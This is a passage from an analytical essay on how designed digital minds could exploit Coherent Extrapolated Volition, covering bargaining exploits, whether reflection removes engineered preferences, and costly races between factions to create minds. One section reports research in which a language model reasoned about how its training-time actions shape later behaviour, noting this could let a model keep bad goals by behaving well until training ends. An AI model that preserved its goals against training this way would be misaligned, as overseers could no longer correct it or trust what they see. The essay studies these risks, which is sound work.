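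This false belief gives the majority a reason to bargain with even small minorities. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, because Kira would enjoy it most. The other 60 strongly object to the pork, and ten of them strongly object to the clams as well. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few delegates rank it first. Since every vote for pork or clams seems to carry a real risk, the delegates will probably settle on curry.

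Arbital suggests a similar parliament for CEV, with delegates for people instead of theories. Each delegate could use most of its limited influence on the issues that matter most to the person it represents, so minorities with strong preferences would have a say.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg pointed out that the imaginary lottery gives great power to people who want others to suffer. The delegates expect that if they fail to agree, the AI will follow the wishes of one voter chosen at random, a "random dictator". Newberry and Ord dislike that name because the delegates negotiate before they vote. Even so, each delegate will judge a proposed deal against what the lottery would bring.

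Suppose a few fanatics believe that all heretics deserve the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics' delegates will vote for it unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates believe that those few votes could decide the outcome, so they agree to a lesser punishment. The lesser punishment can still be appalling if the AI can devise something much worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates and torments vast numbers of minds designed so that a particular heretic will care about them as much as possible.

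Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. He considers a population in which 1% genuinely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Call heaven +1, nothing 0 and hell −100. If there is no deal, the other 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for being left unharmed, an outcome they value at 0. The 1% can therefore "steal the entire future", as Yudkowsky puts it. He concluded that nobody should start the negotiation from a random dictator, and that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

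In the Mars example, if hell is *r* times as bad as heaven is good, the same calculation shows that it takes *H*/*r* designed minds to demand everything. With *H* at 8 billion and *r* at 100, that is 80 million minds. Half as many could demand roughly half the resources, if the value of a future rises in proportion to the resources that go into it. The crueller the minds' wishes, the fewer of them are needed. At 1,000 to one, 8 million could demand everything, and at a million to one, 8,000 could.

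An ordinary person cannot exploit this by making a threat, because the delegates represent what each mind really wants. But if the base is open, a creator could make minds that sincerely want to do harm, so the objection to the parliament does not depend on how many humans would still want to torture others after ideal reflection.

Cederborg describes Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will settle for an unrelated reward, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The more harm Steve wants to do, the larger the reward he can demand. A creator who wanted Mars kept empty, but had no wish to see humans suffer, could make minds that want human suffering most and an empty Mars almost as much. Their delegates would give up the suffering in exchange for an empty Mars, and humans would prefer that trade to suffering.

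### Replies and repairs

Some commenters on Cederborg's 2023 post thought the problem was unlikely to arise in practice. One argued that true fanatics are rare and that perhaps no human would remain one after reflection. Cederborg replied that the parliament gives a bonus to whoever most wants to hurt others, whatever the population is like. Designed minds strengthen this reply because their creator can partly determine the makeup of the population.

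The same commenter suggested that, unlike evolved minds, minds engineered for high welfare might be capable of happiness as intense as their worst suffering. By the formula, if *r* were 1, 8 billion designed minds would be needed to demand everything from 8 billion others. But the threat works on the minds that stand to suffer, and the humans in the base would still have much more to lose than to gain. Another commenter proposed limiting how bad any outcome can be counted. A limit would help only if it brought *r* close to 1, and the AI would then treat the prospect of hell as no more serious than the loss of an equally intense pleasure.

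A more direct repair is to drop the imaginary lottery. Cederborg argued in a 2025 post that this only brings back the power of the majority. Suppose 51% of the population agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% hurt. An AI that always chooses the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would hurt the 49% as much as possible. In ordinary politics, few people would risk a civil war for something they barely want, but a powerful AI could hurt the minority for them at no risk. Humans seldom agree about everything, but a designer can make minds that do. Slightly more than 8 billion such minds would win every vote against the humans in the example.

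The AI might instead keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for plans that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that no such plan exists for a population of billions, because anything the AI does, including doing nothing, will be worse for someone. Even if such a plan did exist, a creator could rule it out by adding one mind that the plan would make worse off.

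Cederborg proposes limiting which wishes count. The AI would consider a wish about a person only if the wish expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer demand anything in return for sparing the heretics, because the AI would ignore the fanatics' wish to punish them. Cederborg considers this kind of control over wishes about oneself necessary but not sufficient for safety.

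I think this is the most promising repair against minds designed to do harm, but it does little about minds that only oppose a plan. A wish to keep Mars empty is not about Steve or anyone else, so it would still count in full. The creator might even exploit the rule by running the designed minds on computers on Mars. A human wish to settle there could then be a wish about those minds, and they would not approve of it.

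## Whether extrapolation would remove an engineered preference

The calculations for the Mars plan assumed that the designed minds would still oppose it after ideal reflection. They might not. One of Wei Dai's readers expected extrapolation to reform Dr. Evil's copies, and it might do the same to designed minds. This washing-out argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineered preferences rest on error or a lack of reflection.
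2. Extrapolation corrects error and supplies reflection.
3. Extrapolation therefore removes engineered preferences, and the tilt disappears with them.

An AI would need great skill to make the second premise true, but CEV already assumes that skill. The claim that engineered preferences rest on error is harder to defend, because the creator decides what they rest on.

### Three minds that want Mars left empty

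Suppose a creator makes three minds, Ada, Bruno and Cleo, who all oppose settling Mars.

Ada opposes settling Mars only because she believes that settlers would wipe out microbes living there. There are no microbes, and her creator planted the belief. When the AI works out what she would want if she knew the truth, she no longer opposes settlement, much as Fred stops wanting box A when he learns that the diamond is in box B.

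Bruno's creator made him envious of anyone who gets to go to Mars, and he rationalises this envy by arguing that Mars is too dangerous. But he also believes that envy is a bad reason to stop people from doing things. He resembles Yudkowsky's Fred, who hates Steve but wishes to be free of hatred. Yudkowsky would have the AI check whether that wish would last. Fred hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will learn that such beings are a myth, but the AI predicts that his wish to stop hating will outlast his belief in them and grow stronger. If Bruno's disapproval of envy is as durable, extrapolation will probably remove his opposition to people going to Mars too.

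Cleo wants Mars to stay empty for its own sake, and none of her other desires conflicts with this one. She knows that settlers would be safe and happy there, and she knows who made her and why. Because she doesn't want an empty Mars as a means to anything else, she can't learn from its consequences that she chose the wrong means.

The washing-out argument works for Ada, but it works for Bruno only because his creator left him with a standard that condemns his motive. It gives no reason to expect Cleo to change, and a creator who knows that the AI will extrapolate can make minds like Cleo.

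Greater intelligence alone might not change Cleo's goal. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that a machine's skill at making paperclips is no reason to expect it to decide one day that it has made enough and adopt another goal. This follows partly from their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals of any kind. A mind with emotions and a social life might change in ways that a paperclip machine would not. Still, their argument implies that idealizing a preference need not improve it, even though they recommend basing machine ethics on ideal preferences.

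### Brandt's test

Philosophers debated a similar test long before CEV. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt wanted to replace talk about what is good with talk about what people would desire after full exposure to the facts. Sennett describes the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The procedure excludes praise, blame, rewards, punishments, the prestige of a therapist and relaxation techniques, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this process, and as rational otherwise.

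Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, goes through four sources of desire that reflection might expose as mistaken:

- A false belief, as when someone wants to become a stockbroker to please parents who would in fact rather see their child happy.
- Advertising or cultural bias, as when someone looks down on a low-prestige job that would be satisfying in practice.
- An untypical example, as when one bite leads someone to fear all dogs.
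- Severe deprivation in childhood, as when someone who grew up poor is driven to accumulate wealth.

Piper doubts that the desire for wealth would disappear. People who reflect on their early poverty may congratulate themselves on escaping it and want money even more, or the desire may be too deep in their character to remove.

Brandt conceded that some desires might resist any treatment because people had "so firmly learned" them at an early age. Under his definition, such desires are rational, which Sennett considers a serious mistake. A man who eats compulsively despite knowing the danger would pass the test, and so would an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family. Someone too withdrawn for any argument to reach would pass with every desire intact. The test depends only on how a particular mind reacts to the facts, not on how it ought to react.

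The creator of a designed mind chooses how it reacts. Brandt's test also relies on the theory that people acquire desires by learning to associate one thing with another. They can weaken the association by pairing the thing with something unpleasant, letting the original pairing lapse, or noticing how the thing differs from similar things. Cleo may have no such association to weaken, because a creator could build in her preference before she has any experiences.

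Sennett mentions that desires could be divided by how exposure to the facts would affect them. It would weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and leave non-rational ones unchanged. An AI that counted only rational desires would disregard Cleo's wish about Mars. But it might also disregard a parent's special love for a child, if learning more about other children would neither create nor strengthen that love.

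### Eccentrics who make no mistake

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the possibility of minds like Cleo in a 2009 paper about "ideally coherent eccentrics". One is a Caligula whose highest aim is to make others suffer. Another, borrowed from Derek Parfit, cares about pain in the usual way, except pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. These characters know all the facts, reason perfectly and have no desires that conflict with their strange ones. Street argues that they are not mistaken, because the only standards that apply to them come from their own values.

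She also explains why such characters seem so hard to believe in. Readers tend to picture a human being, and any human who claimed to be indifferent to pain on Tuesdays would almost certainly have other feelings that conflicted with this. A true eccentric would be more like a visitor from another planet. This supports the washing-out argument for humans, whose cruel or bizarre wishes usually conflict with much else that they want, but not for designed minds, because a creator can leave out the conflicting desires.

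Parfit thought that indifference to future Tuesdays was irrational no matter how coherent the person was. Even if he was right, CEV would not necessarily correct the indifference, because it works out what minds would wish for and has no separate list of correct values to check the result against.

### Choosing among ideal selves

Extrapolation uses a better-informed version of a person as that person's adviser. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel questioned whether one adviser could hold all the necessary information. To compare two ways of life fairly, the adviser would need to know what each is like, but some ways of life feel as they do only to people who have known no other. The adviser could live through them in turn, but each life would affect how the next one felt. If the adviser forgot each life before starting another, and then recovered all the memories at the end, it would still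 be unclear how to weigh the lives.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's character affects how new information changes them. An adviser who could absorb all the information might have a very different character from the original person, who could reasonably ask why the adviser's preferences should settle anything.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the result also depends on which idealization someone chooses. He starts with Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote the goal of making paperclips into a definite place in its design. They could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and check that the goal was still there. Humans have no such place, only a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits from which the idealization has to produce definite values. If a person's values are whatever the idealization produces, nobody can require it to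 leave those values unchanged.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If her ideal self must have all the information, should it read the book? She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Even if her ideal self eventually read every book, the order might affect the values it ended up with. Carlsmith also imagines an idealized self with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, and it cannot explain why to the original person.

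Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealization procedure. The first is to look for one that the facts alone justify, but complete information would still leave open how to balance a simple principle against a strong intuition. The second is to rely on the person's present views about how to reflect, but those views may conflict, and relying on them would put them beyond correction. The third is to use the views the person would hold once idealized. This is circular and too easy to satisfy, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith allows that the plausible procedures might still agree on many things, such as that a given person should not spend their life torturing cats.

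These difficulties affect humans more than Cleo. Her preference is more like Clippy's, so most procedures would leave it unchanged. Two defensible procedures might put average human support for settling Mars at +0.2 and +0.01. Canceling the first would take twenty times as many minds like Cleo as canceling the second. A creator who knew which procedure the AI would use could therefore look for questions on which that procedure leaves humans nearly undecided.

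### Wishes that steer the extrapolation

A creator can also design the wishes that guide a mind's extrapolation. CEV takes account of the kind of person each mind wishes to be. For humans, these wishes can make the result more or less certain. In Yudkowsky's example, someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. But someone unsure what kind of person to become may be unsure about many other decisions as a result. A designed mind need not have this uncertainty. Cleo's creator could make her wish to be steadfast and to care even more about keeping Mars empty, so that the step that leads Fred away from hatred would strengthen her opposition.

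CEV also lets minds decide which of their desires to include. Bruno might exclude his envy, but if his creator had also made him want it included, it would stay. A creator could give Cleo some ordinary human sympathies to make her seem less strange, and also make her want the AI to ignore them whenever they conflict with her feelings about Mars.

Even Ada's false belief might survive extrapolation if the AI let her choose which facts to take into account. Yudkowsky's partial defence is that if Fred refuses to consider that box A might be empty, but would still be indignant to find it empty, his wishes are muddled and count for less. A creator could get around this by making Ada content to oppose the plan even if the microbes turned out not to exist. But then her opposition would no longer depend on the microbes, and she would be much like Cleo.

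The AI could refuse to let wishes about reflection govern the result. Carlsmith questions why they should have priority, since a desire not to be cruel and a desire to be cruel are both just desires. But this priority also lets Fred's better self overrule his hatred. If the AI ignored such wishes in everyone, it would lose one of the main ways CEV improves on people's present wishes. If it ignored them only in designed minds, it would be relying on a rule about how minds came to exist, rather than on extrapolation alone, to remove the tilt.

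Designed minds could also affect what humans would come to want. CEV models people growing up together, on the grounds that company can make them kinder. If the base were open to designed minds, humans might be modeled as growing up with billions of them. Those minds might come to admire human pioneers and drop their opposition to settling Mars. But if a creator had made them patient, charming advocates of an empty Mars, human support for settlement would fall before the AI counted anyone's preferences. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV might decline to extrapolate some social influences, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The AI would need some such rule to separate social influence that improves people from persuasion engineered by a creator.

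### Learning why it exists

A designed mind could disown its preference on learning that someone gave it that preference to tilt the target, if its other values condemned what the creator did. A mind that cared about fairness might still want Mars left empty but ask the AI not to count that wish. A mind that resented being used might want to frustrate its creator's plan. A mind that valued the preference only as its own independent discovery might give it up on learning that it had been engineered.

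The mind might also notice that its creator could just as easily have given it the opposite wish, though this need not weaken the wish. Carlsmith considers whether persuasion might be illegitimate if the same method would have worked for any message. But few people lose their attachment to their home town when they realise they would have loved another just as much had they grown up there. Learning where a preference came from changes a mind only if something in the mind objects, whatever the origin's moral significance. As in Piper's example of childhood poverty, the knowledge could even strengthen the preference, for instance if Cleo is proud that someone made her to protect a planet.

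A single-minded designed mind is less likely to have values that turn it against its purpose, but the AI can recognise it more easily. To pass a similarity test, the creator would want minds with varied and recognisably human lives, and some of these minds might care about honesty, fairness or independence. The more such values the minds have, the harder it is for the creator to be sure that no value will undermine the engineered preference during a thousand years of imagined thought.

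### Trained values in recent AI models

Current AI models offer limited evidence on whether engineered values last. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. It did so unprompted, in tests that did not mention training. In some cases it considered that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when choosing what to do. It saw the goals it was protecting as matching its developers' intentions, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well until training ended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning,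 in which a model repeatedly receives scores for its actions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

None of this is evidence about ideal reflection. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, whereas extrapolation is meant to add knowledge and thought. A model may keep or lose a goal in training without having examined whether it is sound. It is also hard to infer values from behaviour in tests. OpenAI points out that a model may correctly realise that it is taking a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction. By the end of one course of reinforcement learning, some models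 reasoned about such matters so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in training. The evidence does suggest that if an AI extrapolated a mind by simulating it and asking for its opinions, the simulated mind might pretend to have reformed, so the AI would need to examine that mind's motives directly.

### Full and partial convergence

The washing-out argument would be much stronger if reflection led all minds to the same wishes. Parfit hoped for a similar convergence in ethics. He thought people who knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would come to have similar moral beliefs. Even if he was right, Cleo might come to believe that settling Mars would be right and still not want it, and CEV is based on what she wants. Someone could call her engineered preference a distorting influence, but they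 would then need to explain which influences count as distorting.

If all minds would converge on the same wishes, neither adding designed minds nor leaving people out would change the result. The AI could extrapolate the wishes of its builders, or of one passer-by, and get the same answer. Moret's argument that a narrow base risks the interests of those it excludes would lose its force, although the excluded might still be angry enough to fight over the AI. If minds do not converge, there is a stronger reason to include everyone, but the tilt introduced by designed minds can survive extrapolation.

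Supporters of an open base could answer that they would include everyone as insurance, because they don't know whether minds converge. This is consistent, but the insurance is needed only if minds differ after reflection, which is also when designed minds can do the most damage. Humans might also converge with one another, because they share an evolutionary history and many emotions, but not with minds whose creators chose different emotions. The choice of which humans to include would then matter little compared with the choice of whether to include designed minds.

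Reflection seems more likely to bring minds to agree on some questions than on all or none. They might come to agree about cruelty but still disagree about whether an empty planet is more beautiful than an inhabited one. A creator would do best to engineer a preference on a question where thoughtful humans still disagree, because reflection is less likely to remove it.

Convergence could also change only some of the designed minds. Suppose that a fraction *s* of them still oppose the Mars plan completely, while the rest come to share the humans' spread of opinion. If average human support is +0.2, the creator needs 1.6/(1.2*s* − 0.2) billion designed minds to bring the overall average to zero. If 95% of humans support the plan and the AI requires 90% agreement, the creator needs 0.4/(0.95*s* − 0.05) billion to block it.

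| Designed minds that keep their opposition | Number needed to cancel an average of +0.2 | Number needed to block at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 billion | 0.44 billion |
| 50% | 4 billion | 0.94 billion |
| 25% | 16 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 10% | No number is enough | 8.9 billion |
| 5% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Extrapolation can therefore defeat the scheme without changing every designed mind. Once five-sixths of them come to share human opinion, adding more designed minds cannot bring the average down to zero, because those that changed add as much support as the others take away. Blocking is harder to prevent and would still be possible if nine in ten designed minds changed.

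The creator can try to raise the share of minds that keep their engineered preference by making many prototypes, giving each the facts and years to think, and copying only the designs that still oppose the plan. But the AI might later find an argument that none of the prototypes came across, and if every mind had the same weakness, the whole population could change its preference at once. A creator who could not rule this out would have reason to use several designs and to make more minds than the calculation required.

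## Races between factions to create minds

A creator also has reason to make extra minds if a rival is making minds for the opposite purpose. If the base is open to new minds, a faction that creates them gains weight at the expense of factions that hold back.

### A new motive to fight

One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV was to give people no motive to fight over the initial procedure. To illustrate this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore them. They need advice that is good no matter who follows it. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the man to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, since they could not expect him to include only Muslims. By the same reasoning,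 they should do this themselves.

The programmers might still worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim. In Yudkowsky's story, they hope extrapolation will solve this, because they believe people who knew more would accept Islam. An open base would give them another option. They could create 4 billion devout digital minds, bringing the number of Muslims to 6 billion, equal to the number of non-Muslims. Their opponents could anticipate this and create minds of their own. An agreement to include everyone would no longer settle the dispute, because the two sides could still fight over who "everyone" was. Closing the base would avoid this problem, but Moret's proposal requires an open one.

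### A simple model of the race

Economists study wasteful competition for a prize under the name rent-seeking, a term Anne Krueger introduced in 1974. In 1967 Gordon Tullock had argued that monopolies and tariffs cost society more than the usual calculations showed, because firms spend real resources to obtain them. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can win a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its competitors, which leaves it only $1 better off. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, compare Tullock's standard model to a lottery. In the simplest case, a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the money spent on tickets.

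In a race to create minds, each new mind is like a ticket, and the humans who belong to no faction already have one ticket each. Let *H* be the number of these uncommitted humans. Faction *i* makes *x*ᵢ minds at a cost of *c* each, and *X* is the number that all factions make together. The faction's share of the weight is *x*ᵢ/(*H* + *X*). If full control of the target is worth *V* to each faction, and a share of the weight is worth the same share of *V*, then the faction's net gain is

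*V* *x*ᵢ/(*H* + *X*) − *c* *x*ᵢ.

One more mind increases the first term by about *V*(*H* + *X* − *x*ᵢ)/(*H* + *X*)². Before anyone has built a mind, the increase is about *V*/*H*, so factions start building when the cost of a mind falls below *V*/*H*.

Suppose that control is worth $10¹⁵, which is less than ten years of the world's economic output, and that there are 8 billion uncommitted humans. The threshold is then $125,000 per mind. If a mind costs $1,000, the first faction to act does best by making about 81 billion. A second faction's best response is to make 210 billion. The first then has reason to raise its total to 249 billion, and the second to 250 billion.

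The escalation stops when neither faction can gain by changing its number. For two equal factions, this happens when

*V*(*H* + *x*)/(*H* + 2*x*)² = *c*,

which gives about 250 billion minds each. The uncommitted humans keep about 1.6% of the weight. The factions have spent $500 trillion between them, or half of *V*, and neither has gained any advantage over the other. The next table shows what happens with other numbers of equal factions.

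| Factions | Minds each faction makes | Weight left to uncommitted humans | Share of *V* spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 billion | 8.9% | 8% |
| 2 | 250 billion | 1.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 221 billion | 1.2% | 66% |
| 10 | 89 billion | 0.9% | 89% |

Hillman and Long give a general formula for contests in which nobody starts with free tickets: *m* equal rivals together spend (*m* − 1)/*m* of the prize. The formula does not include the ticket price, so cheaper minds do not make the race less wasteful. At $100 per mind, two factions would make about 2.5 trillion minds each and together still spend half of *V*, and the humans' share would fall to 0.16%.

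Unequal stakes reduce the waste. If one faction valued control at $10¹⁵ and the other at a tenth of that, they would spend about $90 trillion between them. The waste can increase if rivals act one after another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that only a few such rivals are needed to use up almost the whole prize, although with two rivals the order makes no difference.

The model assumes that influence is proportional to weight, which is roughly true when the AI averages wishes. Under majority voting, the faction with the most minds could get everything. Hillman and Long describe contests like this, where the highest spender wins and the losers get nothing back. Two equal rivals would each spend a random amount between zero and *V*, so that neither could predict the other's spending, and on average their combined spending would equal the entire prize. A faction that only wanted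 to block a plan might need far fewer minds.

### Defenders, agreements, hardware and welfare

The humans in the model do nothing while factions take their weight. But Tullock compared monopoly to theft, and potential victims of theft also spend money on protection. Suppose that defenders value the human side's weight at *V* and can make minds that reflect the present range of human opinion. They would make about 214 billion of these minds, and the two factions would make 222 billion each. The human side would then have a third of the weight, but the cost of the race would rise from half of *V* to about two-thirds. The humans themselves would have only 1.2% of the weight and would have to trust the new minds to represent them.

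Funding this defence would be difficult because, as Hillman and Long explain, when a whole group shares a prize, each member is tempted to let others pay for it. Once two factions have each made 250 billion minds, one extra defensive mind would be worth about $1,900 to humanity as a whole, nearly twice what it costs, but less than a millionth of a dollar to an average human. Governments could raise the money through taxes, but a small faction or a single rich creator could act sooner.

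Factions with many members would have the same difficulty, so a race is most likely among small, wealthy groups with a strong interest in the outcome.

The factions could also agree to limit the race. If the two in the example acted as one, they would make 81 billion minds in total, and each would have a net gain of $415 trillion, compared with $242 trillion if they raced. This would leave the uncommitted humans with 9% of the weight, which is better than 1.6% but still very little. Each faction would be tempted to cheat. If one kept to its half of the agreement, the other would gain most by secretly making 172 billion minds instead of 41 billion.

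Limits on hardware might help the humans more. Shiller's optimistic projection of chip supply allows for only half of the example's 500 billion minds in 2045, although a faction in a race might devote far more chips to minds than the projection assumes. If hardware limited each faction to 10 billion minds, both would build that many. The humans would keep 29% of the weight, and the factions would spend only $20 trillion.

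Money could also be a limit, since few factions could raise $250 trillion. If two factions each spent $1 trillion on minds that cost $1,000, each would make a billion minds, and the humans would keep 80% of the weight. But if the cost fell to $1 per mind, the same budgets would leave the humans with 0.4%.

The model also counts minds only as a cost, although 500 billion of them might have lives that go well or badly. If their lives were good, the money spent on them would not all be wasted. But competition would push creators to make minds as cheaply as possible. A faction that could make minds for $500 each while its rival paid $1,000 would get about 66% of the weight, and its rival 33%. One way to save money might be to give the minds short or miserable lives. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that companies and states may not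 have a parent's sympathy for the minds they create, and call for regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

### Twelve new peers

Politicians have sometimes added voters whose views they already knew. In the winter of 1711, the Earl of Oxford's government was trying to end Britain's part in the War of the Spanish Succession, against strong opposition from the Whigs in the House of Lords. *By God my Lord, if you can bear this* (Eagles, 2018) describes how Oxford found the Scottish peers and the bishops unreliable, and struggled to rally even the poor lords who received government pensions in return for their votes. He therefore persuaded a reluctant Queen Anne to create twelve more peers.

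The twelve took their seats on 2 January 1712. The *House of Lords Journal Volume 19* lists their introductions, followed by a message from the Queen asking the House to adjourn until 14 January. After a debate, the House agreed. This was the government's first significant victory with its new supporters, and it kept the Whigs from getting ahead of the House of Commons in investigating the Duke of Marlborough. The Earl of Wharton asked sarcastically whether Oxford's new "jury" would speak one at a time or through a foreman.

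Later governments found that the threat of new peers could be enough. In 1832 the Lords were resisting a bill to reform parliamentary elections. William IV reluctantly agreed to create as many peers as the bill needed, and enough of its opponents then stayed away for it to pass. In 1911 the Lords faced a bill to limit their power to block legislation. George V had agreed to create peers if necessary, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had a list of about 250 candidates. The Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114. *Creation of Peers*, a newspaper article from July 1911, called the events of 1711 the only occasion in English history when a government had actually created peers to carry a measure.

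Like the creator of designed minds, Oxford chose new voters for their expected support and needed only enough to outvote the opposition. The later cases suggest that a faction known to be able to make billions of minds might win concessions without making any.

However, the peers had their own interests and opinions. They were mostly wealthy men with noble connections, and Eagles leaves open whether Oxford could keep their loyalty. A creator could make designed minds more dependable, but their preferences would have to last through extrapolation, whereas Oxford needed his peers' support that same day. The other large difference is that only the monarch could create peers, so the Whigs could not respond with twelve of their own and there was no race.

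### Settlers and illegal voters in Kansas

In Kansas, both sides of the dispute over slavery could add voters. The US Congress opened the territory to settlement in May 1854 and let the settlers decide whether to allow slavery. Opponents of slavery in New England set up a company to help people move there. It probably helped about 2,000, but its charter allowed it to raise up to $5 million, and exaggerated reports of its plans alarmed supporters of slavery in neighbouring Missouri. Some Missourians settled in Kansas, and many more crossed the border only to vote.

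In 1856, a congressional committee investigated elections in the Kansas Territory. It found that 1,729 of the roughly 2,800 votes cast for a delegate to Congress in November 1854 were illegal. In one district, only 20 of the 604 voters lived in the territory. In March 1855, about 6,300 people voted for the territorial legislature, although a census a few weeks earlier had counted only 2,905 eligible voters. The committee judged 4,908 of these votes illegal. Supporters of slavery won almost every seat.

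Settlers who opposed slavery refused to recognise the legislature and formed a rival government, and the two sides were soon fighting with guns. The balance changed as more settlers arrived, and in 1858 voters rejected a proslavery constitution by about six to one. Kansas joined the Union as a free state in 1861.

Kansas resembles the race in the model because an open electorate rewarded whichever side brought in more people. Fear of the other side's numbers, even exaggerated ones, also encouraged each side to increase its own. The Missourians who came for a day were a little like Dr. Evil's archived copies, which gain votes without living among the people they outvote. The settlers were more like designed minds with full lives of their own, which would be harder to exclude as not being real members of the population.

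But both sides in Kansas were moving existing people, whose opinions nobody had designed. The supply of willing migrants also limited how many voters each side could add, whereas a faction with enough hardware could keep making minds. Above all, Kansas could hold another election. If an AI's first count of wishes determined who took part in later ones, the losing side might never get a second chance. Even a fair count in Kansas would have left out the enslaved people whose freedom was at stake, because they could not vote.

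### What could stop a race

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. In the model, this choice is hard to avoid because factions benefit from creating minds whenever the added weight is worth more to them than the resources needed to create them. Stopping the race therefore means changing either the weight that new minds add or the resources needed to create them. The added weight could be limited by, for example, making a creator's minds share weight or setting a cut-off date for membership.

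The second approach would make unauthorised minds too expensive to build. If each mind cost $1,000, penalties would have to average more than $124,000 per mind to deter the first faction. If inspectors caught one illegal mind in ten, the fine for each one caught would have to exceed $1.24 million. Even that might not deter a faction that expected to control the future before anyone could collect the fine.

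Regulators would therefore need to find illegal minds before the AI counted them. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including private computers. They suggest that an inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to a computer but could discard its memories after reporting whether it had found a crime, and everyone could examine its source code. They warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

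Punishing the minds themselves might be useless and would often be unjust, because they did not choose to exist. Bostrom and Shulman note that minds designed to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would not fear punishment, so penalties might have to target the creators or the goal. A group of such minds could also spread across several countries and survive action by any one government. No institution controls the world's computers the way the monarch controlled the supply of new peers in eighteenth-century Britain.

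Rival powers could instead sign a treaty, for example to make no minds at all. But if one side secretly made 8 billion for $8 trillion, it would have half the weight when the count began, and discovering the fraud afterwards might be too late. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. The two sides could build one together, though this fails if either can't spot a hidden flaw the other has introduced. Alternatively, the less technically advanced side could design the bot and the other could inspect it, which requires the less advanced side to be able to design a capable enough bot.

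Bostrom and Shulman think AI is more clearly useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. Factions with few human supporters would be the hardest to persuade to accept a treaty against creating minds, because they have the most to gain from a race. Such a treaty could also block digital minds that people want to create for other reasons. Bostrom and Shulman want advanced digital minds to exist and flourish, but prefer ones whose combined preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

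### Values that win competitions

Competition could still shape values even if this race were stopped. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* traces human values to Malthusian competition, the struggle for limited resources that drove evolution. If competition produced the values that humans would bring to CEV, it might also change the values of later minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution among digital minds would let whatever reproduces best in the short run override the values of present governments and voters.

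A race to fill an open base would put similar pressure on values. It would favour factions that care intensely about control, would give up almost anything else for it, and can make minds with few resources. None of these traits makes people more likely to endorse a faction's values on reflection.

A faction could compete without giving up its values, but it would be at a disadvantage if it cared what its successors valued. People who love art could concentrate on making minds, win their share of the weight and return to art afterwards. They would have to make sure, though, that the new minds also loved art and would still love it after extrapolation. A faction that was happy with any successors, as long as they were powerful, could skip these checks and make more minds with the same money.

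CEV might end the competition by giving a single powerful AI a target that everyone had a part in choosing. This would work only if the AI had no serious rivals, because the time and care it spent staying faithful to its target could put it at a disadvantage against AIs that changed their goals more freely.

Creators who expected this would have less reason to race, because the winner might not keep control of the target, but the incentive could remain strong. If each faction in the original example thought control had only a 10% chance of lasting, and valued it at a tenth as much, both would still start building minds once each mind cost less than $12,500. At $1,000 per mind, the two factions would make about 25 billion each, and the uncommitted humans would keep 14% of the weight.

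## An AI system that creates minds to change its own target

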